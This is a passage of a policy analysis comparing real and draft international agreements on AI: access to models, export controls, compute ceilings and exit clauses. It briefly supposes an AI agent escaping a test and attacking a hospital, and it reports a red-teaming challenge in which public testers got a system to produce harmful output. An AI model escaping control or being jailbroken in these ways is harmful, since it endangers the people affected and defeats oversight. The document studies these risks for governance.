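State B's request failed because the imagined treaty had no clause on access to models. Real agreements about AI have the same gap, although a few come closer to addressing access than a cap on training does. As of early December 2026, the only treaty among the main agreements is a European one on human rights. The others are two UN resolutions, a G7 code for developers, a declaration by the United States and nine partners, and a set of understandings between Washington and Beijing.

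### A human rights treaty with wide exceptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. The convention's rules bind a signatory only if it ratifies, and they take effect only after five signatories have ratified, including at least three Council of Europe members. Until it ratifies, a signatory must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only once the convention was in force, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

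The parties agree to keep activities in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the same duties or address the risks those companies create through other suitable measures. This choice was a compromise, as several governments, including the American one, had wanted to leave private companies out. Neither option requires a developer to give anyone abroad access to a model.

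The exceptions matter more for withholding. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights or democracy. A model that nobody outside the developer's laboratory can use is therefore largely exempt. If the developer's staff rely on it for their everyday work, though, one could argue that it is already available for use.

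Even if the United States had ratified the convention before June 2026, a Canadian customer who lost access to Fable 5 would almost certainly fail in a claim under it, whatever her chances under other law. Her best argument would rest on Article 10, which requires activities in an AI system's life to respect equality and the ban on discrimination. But Article 10 refers to the discrimination law that already applies and creates no new protection for foreigners. The US government would also rely on the national security exception, because Lutnick had cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

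In the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, Article 16 comes closest to requiring a state to withhold something. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party only has to make the assessment, and the phrase "it considers" leaves most of the judgement to that party. A government that honestly examined whether to ban automated attacks on hospitals, and decided against it, would have complied. Article 25 obliges the parties to exchange useful information about AI's effects on rights, which they can do without giving anyone access to a model.

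### Recommendations from the UN and the G7

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on non-military AI, both without a vote. The United States led the first, adopted on 21 March, on safe, secure and trustworthy systems for sustainable development. In it, the Assembly calls on states to help developing countries gain fair access to the benefits of AI. A government could provide such benefits by sharing a model's results, such as better flood forecasts, without sharing the model itself.

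China led the second resolution, of 1 July, on building AI capacity in developing countries. It calls for training, joint research and a non-discriminatory business environment. A foreign buyer who lost access to a model because of an export control could reasonably cite the call for non-discrimination. But the resolution qualifies technology transfer with the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", so the technology's holder can refuse.

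Both texts are General Assembly recommendations, so they bind no one. They can still serve as evidence of customary international law. In its nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions may help show that states regard a rule as law, depending on their content and how states adopted them. Adoption without a vote would help the buyer, but the mild wording would not, and the export controls that both sponsors turned to in 2026 are worse for her case.

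In October 2023, the G7 governments issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. Its recommendations include securing model weights against theft. The code has no rule on which customers or countries may use a model, and it does not require governments to supply or withhold one.

### Allies without a claim to access

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure AI supply chains. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration with the United States, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. The State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure other countries. After a second summit in June 2026, Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.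 He notes that critics have called the initiative non-binding and unfocused, but he defends its usefulness.

In the founding declaration, published by the Government of Lithuania, members support "a shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors" and new ties with reliable suppliers. The events of June suggest that Washington did not see this as a promise that American models would stay available, though a partner might. Lutnick's letter made no exception for Pax Silica members. The EU joined while the controls were still in place. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) appeared on 25 June, five days before the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

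A State Department representative told The National that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition rested on that understanding (*At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). This is one government's view, given to a reporter, and it can't settle the meaning of a text that others also signed. But it is useful evidence of what the United States, as the coalition's leader, thinks it has promised.

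At the June summit, 35 economies also signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That commitment concerns domestic AI policy, not whether governments let foreigners use their AI.

### The wording of the San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, convened them and expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement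 to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

The State Department's text, available in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is written as a political commitment. The signatories call themselves "participants", where a treaty would use "parties". Its verbs are "recognise", "affirm" and "declare", never "shall". It has no clauses on ratification, entry into force, disputes or withdrawal.

A document's form alone doesn't settle whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude a treaty. The judges relied on the content of the minutes, which listed commitments the two states had accepted. The same argument would be hard to make about the San Francisco Declaration, whose firmest commitment is a resolve to set up working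 groups.

The definition of "sensitive technologies" comes in two parts. The first describes the things themselves: goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and inputs, together with the means of producing them, if they are "essential to SI supply chains". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a footnote explains that for some participants it refers to artificial intelligence. The second part is a test of harm, which a technology can meet in either of two ways:

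- if someone stole it or transferred it illicitly, or if hostile actors acquired it, they would gain a real military or intelligence advantage or too much economic leverage over the signatories;
- its unauthorised transfer or its misuse could seriously endanger the signatories' economic and national security.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 falls under this definition. The model is software, and Lutnick's fear of foreign military use matches the test of harm. But a finished model seems more like the product of a supply chain than an essential part of it, unless engineers use it to build the next one. Remote use is even harder to fit under the definition, because a subscriber acquires no copy of the model and is covered mainly by the word "misuse".

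What counts as "illicit" or "unauthorised" also depends on some other rule, usually a national one. Giving a Japanese engineer access to Mythos 5 without a licence was unauthorised after Lutnick's letter of 12 June but not after 30 June, because American rules had changed. The San Francisco Declaration contains no list of technologies that would settle what the words cover for all ten governments. It also names no hostile actor, although Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* reports that the signatories had China in mind.

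Signatories have no duty to restrict even a technology that clearly meets the definition. They affirm that safeguarding such technologies is "a shared endeavor" and that each gains from the vigilance of all. The passage closest to a rule on access is in the preamble, where they reaffirm the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" against undue access, influence or control. Each government therefore keeps its own policies, and the cooperation concerns enforcing them. Some summaries go further. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing the unauthorised transfer or leakage of knowledge as a central objective. This is a fair description of the purpose, but it would be wrong to read it as a duty.

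If a company in Singapore sold a Chinese laboratory subscriptions to a powerful model, and Singapore's law allowed the sale, the San Francisco Declaration would not oblige the government to stop it. The United States could still apply diplomatic pressure by arguing that Singapore was less vigilant than a partner should be, and Singapore might well give in. If the sale broke an American export rule, the United States would have a somewhat better case for help, since the signatories stress cooperation on enforcement, but the declaration doesn't specify what help Singapore would owe.

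The signatories recognise the importance of promoting "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but that wouldn't entitle a Singaporean hospital to an American model either. The United States would also decide for itself whether giving access was beneficial.

The working groups may eventually produce firmer commitments. The State Department proposed five, on pro-innovation policy; adoption of AI in key sectors; supply chains; "safe harbors" and security hubs; and security and resilience. The security and resilience group could produce a common licensing policy for models, or a promise by participating countries to exempt one another's citizens from future restrictions.

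The day after the announcement, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. Chinese ministries had proposed export controls on AI a month earlier, so the objection seems unlikely to reflect a general principle against withholding AI.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

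American and Chinese officials were discussing AI before Trump returned to office. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, traces the talks to a 2023 summit near San Francisco. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in principle to hold talks on AI between their governments.

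The US and Chinese governments each published an account of their presidents' meeting in Washington in September 2026. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 26 September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about SI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry listed a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and an incident channel in an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

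The accounts differ mainly over what to call the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but it kept calling the technology artificial intelligence. The difference is probably trivial for now, because Trump ordered his government on 29 September to use the new term for AI generally. It would matter if the two governments ever wrote down a duty to report incidents, because a negotiator could argue that an "SI incident" involves only the most powerful systems, while an "AI incident" might involve a hospital's scheduling software.

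Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, suggested to VOA that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

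It is unclear whether the channel works yet. Kevin Rudd, president of the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was already running. In mid-November, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The later account is more specific and probably more accurate.

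Even a perfect incident channel wouldn't open access to a model. Suppose an American agent escaped from a test and attacked a hospital in Chengdu. Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing and identify the system responsible. The hospital might recover faster if it could use a similar model to find the flaw, but nothing in either September account obliges Washington to provide one. Washington might also withhold details of how the attack worked. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

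### Bessent's version of Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled much of the American preparation, raised expectations before the next summit. He told reporters in the second week of November that the two sides would use the talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI systems, according to Reuters as cited by VOA. Shared testing methods would have come closest to addressing access but still fallen well short, because two laboratories can run the same test on their own models without exchanging them.

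Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a Chinese readout that included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and a plan to develop an "action plan" for the whole relationship. Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

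Bessent described a more definite result to CNBC on 20 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gives two versions of it: that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An air-defence system that chose and shot down a single drone by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

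No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding on military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests. But the court looks for a clear undertaking and an intention to be bound. Bessent was recounting a conversation, and his two versions differ on what the presidents had agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how the rule would work.

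Trump told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but hadn't gone into definitions, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to control or suppress the technology. At the White House on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. A guardrail could one day be a promise to keep certain capabilities from everybody, but so far the word has no agreed meaning that would require such a promise.

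Even if the military rule were binding and precise, it would limit only how the two countries' armed forces use AI. The United States could comply with it whether it refused China every American model or sold China all of them.

### Oversight, disagreement or design

| Instrument | Binding? | Forbids withholding? | Requires it? | Permits it? | Silent on access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | No | No, though parties must consider banning some uses | Not expressly; it exempts national security activities | Yes, partly by oversight and partly by design |
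| UN resolutions of 2024 | No | No, though they urge wider access to AI's benefits | No | Not expressly; technology transfer needs agreed terms | No duty either way, by design |
| G7 code of conduct | No | No | No, though it recommends securing weights | No | Yes on who may use a model; the reason is unclear |
| San Francisco Declaration | No | No | No, though it favours cooperation in enforcing national policies | Not expressly; it takes such policies for granted | No duty either way, by design |
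| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Probably not | No | No | No | Yes, because of disagreement |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Probably not | No | No | No | Yes, because of disagreement |

The Council of Europe's negotiators deliberately left room for national security through the exception in Article 3, but they probably never considered foreign access to models. They finished the text in the spring of 2024, two years before Lutnick's letter, when governments were arguing about the export of chips and weights. The convention is meant to protect people from harmful uses of AI, so its purpose gives little support to a foreign customer who wants more access to it.

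The UN resolutions use the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", which states have used for years in development texts to encourage technology transfer without requiring it. The phrase shows that the drafters considered the possibility of refusal and deliberately allowed it.

The ten governments in San Francisco also considered access, using the word once for a kind they wanted to promote and once for a kind they wanted to prevent. They explained that they stopped at definitions because the working groups' work "must be anchored in a shared understanding of foundational concepts". This suggests they meant to agree on terms first and leave any rules for later. They may also have tried to agree on rules and failed, which a negotiating record might show.

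The United States and China disagree openly about access to AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers use remotely. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In a single interview, Bessent defended both the understanding on military AI and the American lead over China, and saw no conflict between them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, had concluded after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. To find a duty to share models in these understandings, a court would have to add a term that the United States was publicly refusing while it negotiated them.

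## Choosing between prohibition and permission as the default

An agreement on who may use or supply AI capabilities needs a default rule for the cases it does not mention. Those cases may well be the important ones in AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

### Four clauses and one unforeseen model

Suppose a developer in state A finishes a model that can complete an attack on a computer network unaided. The drafters of an AI agreement between A, B and other states did not foresee this, so no annex lists the capability and no council has approved it. The outcome depends on which of four clauses the agreement contains. The wording in the table is invented.

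| Clause | Sample wording | Position on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition unless approved | "No party shall use or supply, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to use or supply, an AI capability that the Council has not approved." | Nobody may use or supply the capability |
| Permission unless listed | "Each party may use or supply any AI capability except those that Annex 1 prohibits." | A may use, sell or withhold it |
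| Minimum standard | "Each party shall give access to the capabilities in Annex 2 only to users who meet the conditions there, and may set stricter conditions." | A may use, sell or withhold it, but must screen users once the parties list it |
| Reserved discretion | "Each party may withhold any AI capability from any state or person, and nothing in this agreement obliges it to supply one." | A may use, sell or withhold it, and B can't base a claim to access on any other clause |

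The prohibition keeps the model away from criminals and also from hospitals that want to test their own defences. As worded, it also stops the developer from testing the model, since a test is a use. The prohibition would need an exemption for testing, like those the Montreal Protocol allows from its bans on ozone-depleting chemicals. A developer could also break the prohibition unknowingly by releasing a model with undiscovered abilities. Requiring approval for each new model would avoid that problem.

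Under the permission clause, A can sell the model until the parties amend Annex 1. If an amendment needs unanimity, A can block it. Even a prompt amendment may come too late if the developer has published the weights. The clause doesn't help B's hospitals either, because "may supply" leaves A free to refuse. B would need wording such as "no party shall restrict the supply of".

A minimum standard stops one lax party from becoming the place where attackers buy access, but only after the parties have listed the capability. A clause reserving A's discretion reduces the danger even less, since A may sell to anyone. A would already be free to refuse access if the agreement were silent, so the clause mainly protects A against implied duties. For example, if another clause promised B "technical assistance", B could no longer argue that the phrase included use of the model.

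Negotiators have to choose one of the first two clauses, but they can add either of the others to it. If they add reserved discretion to a ban on supplying the model, for example, the Council's approval would lift the ban without obliging A to supply the model.

The wording of a list also affects how much it misses. Drafters can define what they prohibit by its purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. An annex that prohibited "any AI capability for breaking into computer networks without their owners' consent" would cover the new model even though nobody had imagined it. It would still miss a kind of danger that nobody had thought about.

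### A draft agreement that prohibits training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a prohibition in fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, whereas the Trump administration uses it to mean AI in general.

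Under Article I, parties may not develop or deploy superintelligence, or permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can tell in advance which project would produce such a system, Article II also presumes that any unauthorised development above the agreement's limits is aimed at superintelligence. Article III sets up a technical body and an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

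The limits themselves are in Article IV, and they apply to training:

- **Above 10^24 operations**, training is forbidden. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ceiling is 10^23.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, the developer must report the run beforehand, disclose its code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must give written approval.
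- **Below 10^22**, nobody needs permission.

The technical body may grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Everything else is subject to a low ceiling, which between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. The largest known Chinese training run of October 2026 used about twenty times as much computing as the ceiling allows, and the computing threshold in China's draft export catalogue is a hundred times higher than the ceiling.

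Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each party must move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly a week to reach 10^22 operations, but two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors track new chips from the factory and check that nobody uses the declared clusters for forbidden training. If they can't check this, the owner must switch the chips off.

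Articles VIII to X restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect, including work on better training methods and more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains allowed. The parties would enforce these limits by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence, protecting whistleblowers and carrying out inspections at short notice.

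The draft agreement would also leave the use of existing models unrestricted. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. Ten months later, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Mythos 5. If the agreement had taken effect that month, Mythos 5 would have been an existing model, so the agreement would have limited its further training but not its use. According to the draft's own commentary, controls on training are not enough once a model can cause catastrophic harm merely by running.

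The treatment of the network-attack model would depend on how its developer had trained it. Training above the ceiling would itself have been a violation. In the middle band, inspectors would have approved the run before anyone could know the result, though the technical body could order a pause if it noticed worrying abilities during training. No article expressly lets the body ban the use of a finished model that falls short of superintelligence. It could lower the thresholds, but only for later training. Below 10^22 operations, the developer would not have had to report anything.

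The draft's only rule on access to other people's models is in Article XIII, on safety tests. It gives parties access to models they did not train only if the owner grants it. This could mean only that states may not use the tests to obtain a rival's model, or it could mean that the owner decides in every case. State B would have no claim to access under either reading. In the preamble, the parties express a wish to preserve access to AI's benefits, but this does not create a duty to supply a model.

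### States that stay outside

The draft withholds computing hardware from states that don't join. Under Article VI, the technical body is expected by default to refuse any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment to them, while chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval. Non-member states may still rent monitored chips over the internet and use the parties' models, though Scher and colleagues mention that parties could cut off both if necessary.

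Parties are free to refuse such sales unless another agreement forbids it. Article XII is harder to justify legally, because it authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, who is developing superintelligence in violation of its limits. These actions may include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A non-party has not consented to the training ceiling or to the parties' promise to tolerate a strike, so neither would bind it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so the parties would have to defend a very broad idea of pre-emption.

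### When the regulator does not answer

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training ceilings. Its writers caution that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. Much of the wording matches the other draft, but the two differ on what happens when a regulator does not respond.

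In the treaty draft, a developer planning a run in the middle band reports it to a new International Superintelligence Agency, and the run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the developer needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so the run stays forbidden if either doesn't respond. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because the agency can extend its deadline as often as it likes, subject to appeals against excessive delay. But the agency still has to act to keep a developer waiting.

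The two drafts also distribute power differently. The treaty draft creates a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. It decides most questions by majority, and neither the United States nor China has a veto. Under the other draft, a Chinese inspector could delay a British company's training run to help a Chinese competitor, and Britain would have to complain to a council on which China has a veto. Concentrating power this way has a practical purpose, because the two countries with the most advanced models would probably not join an agreement that others could tighten against their wishes.

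The treaty draft is stricter on research than Scher and colleagues' proposal. It restricts any improvement in frontier methods that makes AI more capable or cheaper to develop or use, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would allow training runs above a computing threshold, subject to audits of the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, most of them government bodies that test models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Under this proposal, a developer that accepts the audits may continue by default, unless the network pauses its work.

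The burden of proof then becomes crucial. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer hard biology questions without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to provide evidence showing that their models are safe. If testers saw the network-attack model break into a simulated company but couldn't tell whether it could break into a well-defended one, Righetti's approach would probably let the release go ahead, and Miotti and Wasil's would stop it.

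### Why the drafts limit computing power

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They limit training compute instead, the number of operations in a training run, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. Compute also requires chips that inspectors can find and count, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

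Testing a finished model is less reliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can significantly alter a model's score, and that testers can't anticipate every dangerous ability. They cite a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

A test on a finished model may also come too late for a treaty. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Inspectors can monitor a few large data centres much more easily than every small cluster. Deleting a dangerous model doesn't restore trust either, because its developer can't prove to a rival state that no copy remains. The weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

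Where to set the limit is largely guesswork. Among the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the lowest thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. Some proposals have several tiers, in which an international laboratory builds the models above one threshold and nobody may build models above a higher one.

A limit on training compute leaves several routes to dangerous capabilities open. Users can get more from an existing model by writing better prompts, and Article II of the draft by Scher and colleagues expressly excludes prompting from the methods it covers. Letting a model work longer on each problem may also improve its results without further training. Neither method would necessarily enable a model to attack a network unaided, but either could be enough for a model that is already close to being able to.

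Developers also learn to achieve the same result with less computing. Estimates of the annual reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, according to Barnett. At the slower rate, the computing needed for a capability would fall from 10^26 operations today to below a ceiling of 10^24 in a little over four years. At the faster rate, it would take less than 14 months. The research bans are needed mainly because a fixed ceiling would otherwise permit more dangerous models every year.

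Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers banning capabilities directly, such as replicating without human help or carrying out cyberattacks at a certain level. Such a ban would address the danger itself, and the parties would not have to keep adjusting it as training became more efficient. But nobody has yet defined capability levels that developers could not evade, and governments would disagree about which valuable capabilities to leave unrestricted. A compute ceiling is easier to check, but it may restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

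### Comparing the two defaults with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows when each default does better for a capability that nobody foresaw. Let p be the chance that it is dangerous, H the harm if the developer releases it at once, B the monthly benefit if it is harmless, and t the number of months until the regulator decides. Permission costs pH on average, because the harm occurs only if the capability is dangerous. Prohibition costs (1 − p)Bt on average, the benefit that users lose while they wait for a harmless model. Prohibition is therefore the better default when

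pH > (1 − p)Bt, or equivalently p > Bt / (H + Bt).

The numbers in this example are invented, and harm and benefit are in the same arbitrary unit. If H = 200, B = 1 and t = 12, the threshold is 12/212, or about 5.7%. At a 10% chance of danger, the expected loss is 20 under permission and 10.8 under prohibition, so prohibition is better. At 3%, the expected losses are 6 and about 11.6, so permission is better.

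The regulator's speed matters as much as the size of the benefit. If the regulator decides within one month, the threshold falls to 1/201, or 0.5%, and prohibition makes sense even when the danger is unlikely. If the decision takes years, prohibition needs a much stronger justification.

If another developer publishes an equivalent open model after four months, anyone can use the capability from then on. The prohibition then averts only a quarter of the harm, 50 instead of 200, and forfeits four months of benefit instead of twelve. The threshold rises to 4/54, or 7.4%. The increase is small because the open model reduces both the harm averted and the benefit lost. If the prohibition averted only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would be 4/24, or 16.7%. How quickly open models catch up therefore matters to negotiators, and Finke estimates that Chinese models are generally about seven months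 behind American ones.

The rule assumes that a capability is either dangerous or useful, but a model that finds flaws in networks can be both, and delaying it also delays defenders in fixing those flaws. The rule also assumes that everyone obeys the prohibition and that the regulator eventually decides correctly, and it leaves out the cost of inspections. Because it adds up gains and losses across countries, a state that expects most of the benefit and little of the harm would reject the result.

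Reversibility is missing too. H is smaller for a hosted service than for published weights, because the developer can shut down the service but can't recall the weights. The same agreement could reasonably permit hosted access by default and prohibit the release of weights until a regulator approves the release.

The calculation is least useful when H includes human extinction. If H is large enough, almost any p favours prohibition, and the parties are left disagreeing about whether p is meaningfully above zero. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify their agreement. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million and gives great weight to medical progress could use the same formula and reject the agreement.

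### How a prohibition ends

A prohibition also needs a rule for relaxing it if AI becomes safer. Finke surveyed the exit clauses of earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found none that set specific criteria for ending a treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most only regulate how a dissatisfied party may leave.

He assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed on a compute ceiling and that some outsiders could still develop frontier AI, though with much less capacity. The parties would loosen the agreement by raising the ceiling in steps. He judges possible conditions for raising it mainly by how accurately they track the danger, then by how much sovereignty they leave the parties, then by how easily the parties can verify them, and last by whether they have precedent.

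| Condition for relaxing the ceiling | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the ceiling stays until all parties agree to end it | Medium | Low | High |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
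| Parties define the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated |

Preparedness means both research on AI safety and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It scores best on accuracy but is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours, none had succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its ceiling after the first result would have relied on false reassurance.

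The incident condition is easier to check but easier to manipulate, since someone who wanted to keep the prohibition could deliberately cause an incident. A lack of incidents with today's models is also weak evidence that the models a higher ceiling would allow are safe.

Finke recommends a combination, in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a party could also withdraw with four months' notice.

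Finke bases the notice period on how fast an outsider could catch up. The fastest completion of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a party that saw an outsider start building could withdraw before the data centre was ready. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice, and the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. They worry mainly that a state will leave in order to race ahead. This would be easier under Finke's proposal, which has a shorter notice period and doesn't require the state to surrender its hardware.

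The two proposals also set opposite defaults for when the parties disagree. Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date, so the prohibition continues until the United States and China both accept a change. Under Finke's proposal, the parties must agree to extend the prohibition, so it seems to lapse if they can't. A government that wanted to resume large training runs could obstruct the talks for five years. Developers might also prepare for the expiry date, a weakness of fixed time limits that Finke notes. He accepts these risks because states are more likely to join, and comply with, an agreement they can leave.

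### The case against prohibition

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and markets, and giving up America's technological lead. Critics can add that defenders would lose tools against existing dangers. For example, a hospital that couldn't use the network-attack model to find its own weaknesses would remain exposed to ordinary criminals. On this view, governments should permit such models and help defenders use them first.

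The draft's reply is that attackers may get ahead before defenders have repaired their systems, and that some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may remain easier to carry out than to stop. This is persuasive for biological weapons but less so for software, where a developer can give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Early access still helps only defenders who can repair their systems quickly.

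A prohibition also restrains only those who comply with it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They argue that the two governments could bring in nearly everyone else through pressure and access to chips, and they suggest starting with modest measures such as joint declarations and information sharing. Their plan therefore depends on cooperation between two governments that were still in dispute over chips in November 2026.

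Another objection is that the agreement would give governments too much power. Inspectors would monitor data centres, governments would keep track of researchers, and officials would decide which ideas scientists may publish. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse this power but consider the alternative worse, because without the agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument holds only if superintelligence is likely soon and its makers can control it. Anyone who doubts either point would compare the agreement with ordinary licensing of AI models, which requires far less surveillance.

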